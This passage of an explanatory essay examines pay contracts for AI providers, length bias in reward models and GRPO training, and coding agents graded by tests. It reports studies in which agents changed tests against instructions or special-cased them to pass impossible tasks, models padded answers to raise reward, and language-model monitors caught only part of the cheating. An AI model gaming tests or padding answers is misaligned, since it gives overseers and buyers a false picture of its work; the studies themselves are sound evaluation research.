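τ is the activation threshold. If the share is no higher than τ, even the first token doesn't pay for itself and the provider produces nothing. Above it, quality is M(1 − τ/α) and the buyer keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α), which is largest when α = √τ.

With M = 80, k = 0.001 and c = 0.002, τ is 0.025:

| | Best share for the buyer | Provider keeps the full value |
|---|---|---|
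| Share α | 0.16 | 1 |
| Tokens | 1,840 | 3,690 |
| Accuracy | 67 | 78 |
| Provider's profit | 7 | 71 |
| Buyer keeps | 57 | 0 |

The buyer settles for 11 points less accuracy because giving the provider the larger share would cost more than the improvement is worth. So even the best contract of this kind leaves some worthwhile work undone. The buyer could get the full 78 by letting the provider keep all the value and charging it an upfront fee of up to 71. But few providers would pay to work for a customer, and Sreenivas and Larson accept that this arrangement is often unrealistic.

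When the provider can choose between models, quality can jump as the share rises. Sreenivas and Larson compared two small open models, Llama 3.2 with one billion and with three billion parameters, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They set the larger model's cost per token at four times the smaller one's. They also allowed for the tokens a model uses before it gets anything right. Their fitted values imply the following:

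| Share | Model the provider uses | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1 billion | 510 | 43 | 37 |
| 0.36 | 1 billion | 690 | 47 | 30 |
| 0.37 | 3 billion | 590 | 71 | 44 |
| 0.60 | 3 billion | 700 | 75 | 30 |

Raising the share from 0.14 to 0.36 mostly wastes the buyer's money, because the provider only runs the small model for longer. At about 0.37, the larger model becomes more profitable and accuracy rises by more than 20 points. Token use also falls, so a buyer who judged effort by length would conclude that the provider was making less effort. The buyer does best with a share just above this threshold. A buyer who could specify the larger model and verify its use would pay a share of only 0.23 and keep 49.

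Sreenivas and Larson's curve closely fitted the results of six small open models on nearly 3,000 questions from MATH and about 12,000 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then let a learning algorithm choose models and token budgets by trial and error. With the two Llama models, it switched between them at a share of 0.41 on MATH (the theory predicted 0.37) and 0.63 on MMLU-Pro (predicted 0.59). The other switches were within about 15 per cent of the prediction. In one pairing the algorithm never chose the more capable model, which used nearly 1,000 tokens before it got anything right.

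This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Sreenivas and Larson set most of the prices so that a switch would occur, and built the form of the theory's profit equation into the algorithm's inputs. However, a simpler algorithm behaved similarly after more training. The experiment supports the assumed link between tokens and accuracy, but no real provider took part.

### Inspecting only some of the answers

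Measuring quality costs money too. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) presents contracts in which the buyer starts with a cheap check and pays for a thorough one only if the first gives certain results.

They calculated one such contract from existing ratings of answers to 805 prompts. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the thorough check was a human reviewer's comparison of the answer with GPT-4 Turbo's. Under the best contract, the buyer pays 3 cents for a long answer without further inspection. The buyer sends short answers to the reviewer and pays 47 cents for each one the reviewer prefers to GPT-4 Turbo's.

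These terms made GPT-4o the provider's best choice and left the buyer with an expected gain of $1.00 per answer, 14 per cent more than under the best contract with a fixed checking routine. According to *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), that routine checked only length. The figures assume that beating GPT-4 Turbo's answer is worth $2 to the buyer.

In a second calculation, the buyer tested a coding model on two software problems and could then pay to test it on eight more. When testing was cheap, the buyer's best choice was to continue if the model had solved both problems. When testing cost more, the best choice was to continue only if the model had failed both, presumably because a good model seldom fails both, so the buyer pays for fewer tests. At a still higher cost, the second round of tests was not worth paying for.

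A cheap first check that is uninformative can make the contract worthless to the buyer. In an example from Saig and colleagues, a capable model costs £1 more than a useless one and produces £2 more value (the currency is added here). If the check can't distinguish the two models and an inspection costs £1, the buyer spends the full £2 of extra value, half on the inspection and half on the provider.

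Inspecting answers at random seems to solve this, but in theory the buyer could keep making inspections rarer by raising the payment. A buyer who inspects one answer in ten and pays £10 if it is good could instead inspect one in 1,000 and pay £1,000. The provider would expect the same income, while the buyer would spend a hundredth as much on inspection. In the limit, inspection costs almost nothing and the provider's income depends on a tiny chance of a huge payment. Saig and colleagues rule this out with restrictions such as allowing an inspection only to reduce the payment.

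### Customers who can leave at any time

Most customers use AI services with no fixed end date and can leave when they like. Velasevic and colleagues show that this can undermine contracts that would otherwise work.

Suppose the buyer pays for each solved task and leaves after the first success. The provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it picks the model with the lowest cost per success. On the leaderboard figures, Opus would cost about 2.7 times as much per success as Sonnet, so the provider would use Sonnet. If passing the test means the task is done, the buyer loses only the time spent on extra failures, but a weak test could also let through worse work. A contract that pays only for an unbroken run of successes gives even weaker incentives if the buyer leaves after the first failure, because the provider then never gets paid and has no reason to use anything but the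 cheapest model.

Velasevic and colleagues derive the contract with the lowest maximum payment that works whenever the buyer leaves. It uses a running score, M (not the accuracy ceiling above), which starts at 1. After each task, the buyer multiplies M by

(chance of this result with the cheap model) ÷ (chance of this result with the promised model).

In the leaderboard example, each success multiplies M by 0.82 and each failure multiplies it by 1.28. The buyer pays a fixed sum on leaving if M is 1 or less, which here means the model solved at least about 56 per cent of the tasks. The sum must satisfy the earlier inequality, B(a − b) ≥ the extra cost, even if the buyer leaves at the moment that requires the largest payment.

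This can be harsh on an honest provider. If the buyer leaves after one task, a provider that used Opus goes unpaid 39 per cent of the time. Raising the cutoff above 1 protects the provider better but requires a larger payment. A cutoff of 20 would leave an honest provider unpaid at most one time in 20, by the betting argument behind the token audits. But a buyer who left after one task would then pay whether or not the model had solved it, so the incentive would disappear. Judging a month's work at a time would help, because each step would then be based on more evidence.

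Velasevic and colleagues also tested whether a contract aimed at one substitution would deter others. A contract designed to stop a provider from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made every other Claude model on the leaderboard less profitable than Sonnet 4.5. But in an artificial example, a contract of this kind failed to deter some substitutes that were both worse and more expensive than the one it targeted. The leaderboard covers only 50 tasks, and the calculations treat success on each task as independent of success on the others.

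### Whether a model responds to stated pay

These contracts are meant to change what the provider does. A buyer might also try writing the pay terms into the AI agent's instructions. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that it is useful to treat agents themselves as maximising money, partly because providers may build their own interests into their agents. They concede that an agent's response to incentives is "less clear" than a person's and depends on its training.

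Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's main example concerns the provider more than the model. Users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse at complex work. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed this to two changes: the model now decided how long to think, and its default effort level was medium. These were Anthropic's settings, and they would have had the same effect on a model with no knowledge of money. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also cite research in which language models simulate people in economic experiments, but a model that can predict how a worker would respond to a bonus would not necessarily work harder if offered one.

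*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested the effect of stated pay more directly. Su gave models 60 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions from documents, and a program checked the answers. Half the runs used neutral instructions. In the other half, the instructions added that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". Su also varied the resources. In the basic version, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had one attempt and a limited thinking budget. In the other version, most tasks went to the more expensive Kimi K3.1 Pro with a larger budget, and failed answers got a second attempt.

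With basic resources, the success rate was 90 per cent under neutral instructions and 87 per cent with the bonus and the threat, a difference of two tasks (p = 0.62). With more resources, it was 100 per cent under both sets of instructions, at more than four times the cost. A stronger model with a second try would be expected to do better, so the improvement is not evidence that the extra resources motivated the model.

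The experiment is too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Nearly all the failures came from 15 scheduling tasks, each task ran once under each condition, and only the DeepSeek model had room to improve. Su also proposes a measure of responsiveness, the percentage change in value per unit of cost when a lever such as the bonus changes by 1 per cent. The estimate for bonuses, 0.04, is indistinguishable from zero. But it comes from a simulation in which Su wrote the rule for how the agent reacts, so it doesn't measure how any real model behaves.

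Lennart Meincke and colleagues found a similar result with older models in *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025). Offering a tip or making a threat generally had no significant effect on scores on two difficult question sets, although it changed answers to individual questions in ways that were hard to predict.

Models do seem able to follow a pay rule when told to. Sreenivas and Larson asked three larger open models to act as the provider, told them the share on offer and instructed them to maximise profit. All three chose the more capable Llama model more often as the share rose towards the predicted switching point, though they bought fewer tokens than would have been most profitable. Because the models were told to maximise profit, the result doesn't show that a model would respond to its share without that instruction. The evidence on stated pay is thin and gives a buyer little reason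 to expect better work from promising a bonus.

### When the provider can raise the score without better work

All these designs assume that the provider can improve the measured score only by doing better work. The provider chooses only which model to run and, in Sreenivas and Larson's design, how many tokens to buy. Their paper doesn't cover how to measure quality and uses tests with answer keys. Buyers wouldn't need to pay for answers they already had, and Sreenivas and Larson name tasks without known answers as future work.

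Suppose the provider in the earlier example, whose share is 0.16, can raise the score without improving the answer, at a cost of 0.05 per point. It will improve real accuracy only while the next point costs less than 0.05, so it stops at 690 tokens and an accuracy of 40. It then fakes the other 60 points. The buyer sees a perfect score and pays more than before, although true accuracy has fallen from 67 to 40.

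A larger share makes this worse, because the provider profits from any trick that costs less per point than its share. In the Llama example, the buyer had to raise the share to 0.37 to get the better model, which would also make more expensive tricks profitable.

Even thorough inspection misses bad answers if the provider can avoid it. Under the contract that paid 3 cents for any answer over 250 characters, a provider with a short, bad answer could add a sentence or two and collect the 3 cents without an inspection. The calculation did not account for this, because the provider could choose between three models but could not edit their answers.

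## Training rewards that favour longer answers

A buyer who pays for any answer above a certain length gives the provider a reason to pad. Language models can also learn to pad during training. Developers mean to reward good answers, but the reward sometimes rises with length, or the penalty for a failed answer is smaller when the answer is long.

### How a liking for good answers becomes a liking for long ones

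Many tasks, such as explaining a medical condition, have no answer key. Developers therefore collect pairs of answers to the same question, record which one people preferred, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the choice. The reward model gives each answer a score, R, and the usual rule for turning two scores into a prediction is

chance that people prefer answer 1 = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

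The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 56 per cent of pairs, perhaps because longer answers tended to contain more information. A reward model that used only length would fit these choices best by scoring the longer answer 0.24 points higher. A language model trained with that reward model would then gain the extra points for writing a longer answer, even if the added words contained no information.

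In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much longer answers contributed to the rise in reward during training. They trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and computer-generated preferences about dialogue (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other causes, they grouped answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and checked how much the reward had risen within each band.

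| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the untrained model, usual reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the untrained model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

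The last row comes from models rewarded only for approaching a target length. They did about as well as models trained with the usual reward. However, picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model worked much less well on two of the three sets, so training on length must have changed more than the word count. The win rates also came from simulated human judges, which may have favoured long answers.

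The preference data favoured length only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with it (0.55 to 0.72). Singhal and colleagues found that the models learned little from most pairs of answers. The models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

Benchmarks also favoured longer answers. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline's win rate against itself is 50 per cent by definition. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, raised this rate to 64.3 per cent by asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible, and lowered it to 22.9 per cent by asking the model to be concise. They then fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, and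 recalculated the win rates with that difference set to zero. This narrowed the range to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. The corrected rankings also correlated slightly better with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers (0.98 instead of 0.94).

### Reward models and judges in 2026

Developers have since tried to remove the bias, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer nearly three times as long. A reward model without length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded. An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and more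 often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to discourage wordiness.

Findings conflict on whether language models used as judges favour longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long but no better, so that a tie was the right verdict. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about zero for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time.

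Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among them, so newer models can't explain why the result differs from Soumik's. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers from a standard benchmark, whereas Soumik held the content fixed and added words. A judge might show no length bias on ordinary answers and still favour padded ones. Soumik's test is closer to training, which tends to reinforce whatever raises the score, but its sample of 50 pairs is small. Norman and colleagues also caution that their result rests on one set of judging instructions and one measure of length.

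Developers increasingly give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, which can bring the length bias back. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), about 90 per cent of that rubric's weight was for things the answer should mention, and a long answer mentions more of them. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent.

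Shortening the answers may not solve this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that answers 42 per cent shorter were no more appropriate to the question, and so calls length "the vehicle, not the cause". It worked better to group and rewrite the criteria so that the judge no longer just added up points. When both methods were limited to 2,048 tokens, the regrouped rubric won 83 per cent of the blind comparisons in medicine that had a clear winner.

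### Why wrong answers can grow longer

For mathematics and some programming, a checker can mark the final answer, so developers don't need a reward model. Although the checker's reward doesn't depend on length, a common training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can still encourage a model to make its wrong answers longer.

For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO scores each answer against the rest of its group:

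A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If half the answers are right, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Training makes the tokens of a right answer more likely and those of a wrong answer less likely. GRPO also divides the adjustment by the length of the answer:

| Adjustment per token | Answer of 100 tokens | Answer of 1,000 tokens |
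|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | −0.01 | −0.001 |

A wrong answer ten times as long as another gets a tenth of the penalty per token, so training favours longer answers among wrong ones but shorter answers among right ones. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), answers should therefore tend to lengthen when the model often fails and shorten when it often succeeds.

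Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that dividing by length has no basis in the mathematics. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over the tokens. The standard way to raise the expected reward multiplies that whole sum by A, which gives every token the full weight. Liu and colleagues removed the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They called the corrected method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right".

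Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with their corrected version by training a small Qwen model on competition mathematics. Under both methods, answers lengthened as the model improved. Under GRPO, they kept lengthening after the improvement had slowed, which the correction largely prevented. On five mathematics benchmarks, the corrected method made wrong answers much shorter and kept accuracy about the same. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's division by answer length may also explain some of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during training. Many researchers had taken that growth as a sign of developing reasoning. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older training method.

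Wrong answers could also be longer because hard questions take more work and the model gets them wrong more often. Comparing training methods therefore gives better evidence than comparing right and wrong answers. In another such comparison, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on right answers, as the mechanism predicts.

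The size of the effect is less certain. In a test on only 100 questions, reported in *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left right ones at 212. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, the bias is minor in GRPO because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance. Correcting the bias also makes the training signal noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

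### Length penalties and answers that are too short

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for length, and this can work. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without a penalty wrote longer and longer final answers while its reasoning stayed the same length, whereas with the penalty, answers and reasoning grew together.

The details matter a great deal, though. A common formula gives a right answer 1 − γ × length and a wrong answer 0. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) shows why this is harsher than it looks when GRPO compares answers within a group. If n of the G answers are right, with an average length of L, then before any division by the standard deviation a right answer scores

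A = (1 − n/G) − γ × (its length − (n/G) × L).

Suppose two of eight answers are right, one with 600 tokens and the other with 1,400. Their average is 1,000, but the formula compares each with a quarter of that, or 250, so even the shorter one counts as 350 tokens too long. The standard is strictest when few answers are right, which usually happens on the hard questions that need the most reasoning.

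Penalising wrong answers for length is riskier still. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) rewarded brevity in right answers and varied the penalty on wrong ones. Every penalty tested, even one 30 times weaker than the reward for brevity, eventually made the model write very short and less accurate answers. Without a penalty on wrong answers, one run used 59 per cent fewer tokens and still got 84.4 per cent of the questions right. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why even a small penalty had this effect. If every answer to a hard question is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division magnifies that difference, so the model learns to give short wrong answers.

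Length penalties can also remove reasoning the answer needs. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the whole answer cut reasoning by more than 56 per cent on average, but accuracy on one mathematics benchmark fell by 3.9 per cent. A fixed penalty for every step seriously harmed performance on harder competition problems. The paper's own method, which varies the penalty from step to step, cut the average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens with no loss of accuracy.

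Training can instead set a token budget. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeds the budget. Suppose a model that keeps working will either find the right answer in time or exceed the budget. Continuing then has a higher expected reward than giving a wrong answer immediately only if its chance of success is above 50%. The method also applies a separate length penalty that varies with difficulty and is strongest for easy questions.

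Another approach is to reduce the influence of length on the reward model's scores. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the Stack model wrote shorter answers and judges preferred them. On WebGPT, the same change left the reward model barely more accurate than chance. Fein and colleagues instead found a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates wordy from concise correct answers, and removed it. This reduced the bias in both the older and the newer models, and lowered average accuracy on a general test by less than one percentage point.

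A model can also respond to a length penalty by changing something nobody measured. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with and without one. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" take up tokens, and reward models already tend to score them lower. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough to rule out such a side effect.

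### How far the likeness to hourly billing goes

Clients pay for hours because they can count them and can't easily see effort or skill. Similarly, training rewards come to favour length because it often accompanied the quality people were looking for. Hours and length are both easier to increase than quality, so rewarding them makes them less reliable signs of it. A token budget, like a ceiling on hours, still leaves room for padding below the limit. Rewarding brevity can reduce accuracy, as it did in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, much as Holmström and Milgrom's bricklayer neglected his wall ties when he was paid by the brick.

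A supplier who bills by the hour at a profit gains from every extra hour, whereas a reward model may score longer answers higher, lower or the same. Nobody agreed how much length should change the score, and developers have to test each reward model to measure the effect.

GRPO fits the comparison worst, because it doesn't reward length. Its nearest equivalent is a contract with the same fine for every failed job, however long the supplier worked on it. A firm that expected to fail would stop early, because each further hour would cost it money. A model in training has no such expense, so its failed answers can grow longer.

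Longer reasoning often improves accuracy, as in Sreenivas and Larson's curve, and Liu and colleagues' corrected method still produced longer answers while the model was improving. The comparison with hourly billing is therefore most misleading if it suggests that long answers are generally padded. A large hourly bill can also reflect either useful work or padding, but a developer can find out which more easily than a client can. The developer can train two copies of a model with different length penalties, give them the same questions and see whether accuracy falls, while a client can hardly ask the same firm to repeat a job in half the time.

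## Coding agents graded by tests

Developers can often grade a program without a reward model by running tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected one. If the argument about the Edinburgh school walls applies here, an AI agent will satisfy the tests and neglect whatever they don't cover. Researchers have checked this by asking programmers to read code that had passed the tests.

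### A fixed-price job without a warranty

The best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench, consists of issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. The agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before a person resolved it. After the agent changes the code, the grader runs tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The agent never sees the tests and must pass all of them to pass the task. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that programmers checked for fairness.

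The research organisation Epoch AI evaluates new models on this set. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI tells the model not to change any tests. It also blocks internet access and deletes the project's later history so that the model can't look up the human solution.

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in 2025, adds real prices. Its 1,488 tasks come from freelance jobs at Expensify, an expense-management software company. According to Expensify, the jobs paid $250 for simple bug fixes and up to $32,000 for complex features. In some tasks the model writes code, and the tests imitate a user working through the whole app. In others it chooses among several proposals and scores if its choice matches the original manager's. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, a 2025 survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2 per cent of the coding tasks and 44.9 per cent of the management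 tasks. At the original prices, it would have earned $403,000 out of about $1 million. These scores are out of date, since LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer*, a page that collects published results, lists GPT-5.1 Codex at 66.3 per cent.

The freelancers worked under a fuller contract than the models. Under Expensify's guide for contributors, two people review the code and can ask for changes. Expensify pays at least seven days after the code reaches all users. If the change is found to have caused a new bug in that time, Expensify deducts half the payment and withholds the rest until the bug is fixed. The penalty also applies to the contributor who reviewed the code, so at least one reviewer has a reason to look for faults.

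| | Expensify's freelancers | AI agents on the coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Issue and an accepted proposal | Issue |
| Acceptance | Two reviewers | Tests |
| Payment or score | Agreed price, less 50% for each later bug | All or nothing |
| Bugs found after acceptance | Delay and reduce payment | No effect |
| Reputation | Can affect future work | No effect |
| Negotiation | Before and during the review | None |

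On a $1,000 job, a later bug costs the freelancer $500, so an extra hour of checking at $60 is worthwhile if it has more than a 12 per cent chance of preventing one. On the benchmark, the same hour helps only if it changes a test result. The Indian software firm had a reason to take care under a fixed price because it paid for its own repairs, and the benchmark has no equivalent. A graded task therefore resembles a fixed-price contract without most of the restraints on a human supplier.

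Developers also train models on tasks like these and reward them for passing the tests, so gaps in the tests can affect how a model writes code on other tasks.

### Code that passed the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of what the tests miss. It recruited four open-source maintainers, who decide whether to merge a proposed change, or patch, into a project's code. Two were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from pytest. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly. They reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the tests. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and either accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason.

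The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34 per cent would become 50 per cent.

After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that of every 100 attempts, about 58 passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23, or 34 after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

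The 68 per cent is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. If the true figure were 61 per cent, the gap would be about 20 points, and if it were 75 per cent, about 27. So the gap is unlikely to come from fussy reviewers alone. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent ready. Most human patches met that standard, but the agents again scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

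Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions, for breaking other parts of the program, and for failing to solve the problem. The balance differed between models:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests, for 95 issues | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | The oldest model in the study |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more passes, but more patches that did not solve the problem |
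| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Few extra merges; more patches failed only on code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than Anthropic's models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Improvement mainly in code quality |

The merge rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but this difference mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best when released.

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after comments, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR made the review easier for the agents by asking maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude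 Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the human author's tests in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four came with too few tests of their own, three lacked adequate documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the whole job had taken.

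These projects had unusually high standards, and METR's staff were not their maintainers. A small company that wanted a quick script might have accepted the code as it was.

### What happens to agents' patches in real projects

Outside these studies, projects merge most of the code that agents submit. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that projects had merged 71 per cent of 33,596 patches from five agents on GitHub.

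That figure is a poor measure of quality, though. With some agents, the person who ran the agent usually merges the patch too. Many rejections also have little to do with the code. Of 600 rejected patches that Ehsani and colleagues sampled, 38 per cent received no meaningful human attention and 23 per cent duplicated other work. Reviewers called only about 6 per cent incorrect or incomplete, although another 17 per cent failed automatic checks.

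*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied patches meant to make software faster or use less memory. It re-tested 30 merged patches that included a change to the tests, running the code to check whether they delivered the claimed improvements. Eighteen delivered a real improvement, three improved less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen changed how the program behaved in ways their descriptions did not mention, on inputs their tests did not cover.

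Many of the tests that came with these patches could not have detected a failure. In 17 of the 28 cases where Qi and colleagues could run the tests on the old code, it passed too. For another patch, an agent set its own acceptance standard too low. Its test allowed 100 milliseconds, more than 2,000 times as long as the old code took (about 41 microseconds). Qi and colleagues chose patches that were easy to run in isolation, which they think may have exaggerated the failure rate.

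They also found that maintainers of real projects accepted 31 to 37 per cent of performance patches from agents with little or no track record in the project, and 70 per cent from agents with the longest. Reputation might therefore reward good work, but the difference might also reflect maintainers who were already inclined to accept AI patches.

### Defeating the test

Coding agents can cut quality, much as a builder might set wall ties badly, or defeat the check, much as a builder might forge the inspection certificate. The patches in METR's studies mostly did the job to some extent but fell short on things the tests didn't cover. In other cases, an agent passes the tests with code that contradicts its instructions.

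Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured this with coding tasks that agents could not pass honestly. They took tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench and the simpler LiveCodeBench, and changed the tests to conflict with the written specification. For instance, a test might require 3 where the specification implies 2. They told the agents to follow the specification, so an agent could pass only by violating it. In the standard set-up, the agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten tries.

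GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54 per cent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On a simpler benchmark, it passed only 2.9 per cent of the tasks with one wrong result. Some agents changed the tests despite being told not to, and others wrote code that treated the tests as special cases. More capable models generally did these things more often, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did them less often than the older Sonnet 3.7.

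Small changes in the arrangement had large effects:

| Change | Effect on tasks the agent could pass only by cheating |
|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, simpler benchmark | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help, SWE-bench | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%; much less effect on Opus 4.1 |
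| Hidden tests, SWE-bench | Fell almost to zero |
| Several tries instead of one, SWE-bench | Average over all models rose from 33% to 38% |

The strictest instructions told the agent to stop if a test contradicted the specification and explain why. The looser ones told it only to implement the specification without changing the tests, and sometimes also to pass them all, so the agent had to work out what the buyer would want when the tests and the specification conflicted. Letting the agent ask for help gave it some of the room to negotiate that a fixed-price contractor normally has, and this removed most of the problem for two of the models.

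Hiding the tests also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. The buyer could instead let agents read the tests but not change them, which preserved performance and stopped some of the cheating. Zhong and colleagues also used language models as monitors, which caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the simpler benchmark but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench.

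The agents in METR's studies could not see the tests, so cheating is unlikely to explain their poor code quality. METR checked for special treatment of the tests in its August study and found none, though it had to exclude several runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

Removing internet access doesn't fully solve that problem, because a model may have seen the solution in training. OpenAI found in February 2026 that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one, its reasoning mentioned an option that the project added in a later version, and included the prediction that "hidden tests will check new behavior". The model broke no instruction, but the pass showed that it remembered the project, and a buyer with a new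 program can't rely on such memory.

### Tests that reject good work

Buyers can also write a test that rejects work they would have wanted. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of those tasks (about 82, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark).

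About a third of the audited tasks had tests that required details a good solution didn't need. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation". That name did not appear in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Almost a fifth of the tasks had tests for features missing from the description. In one of these, the description covered a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests covered three because the human patch had fixed all three.

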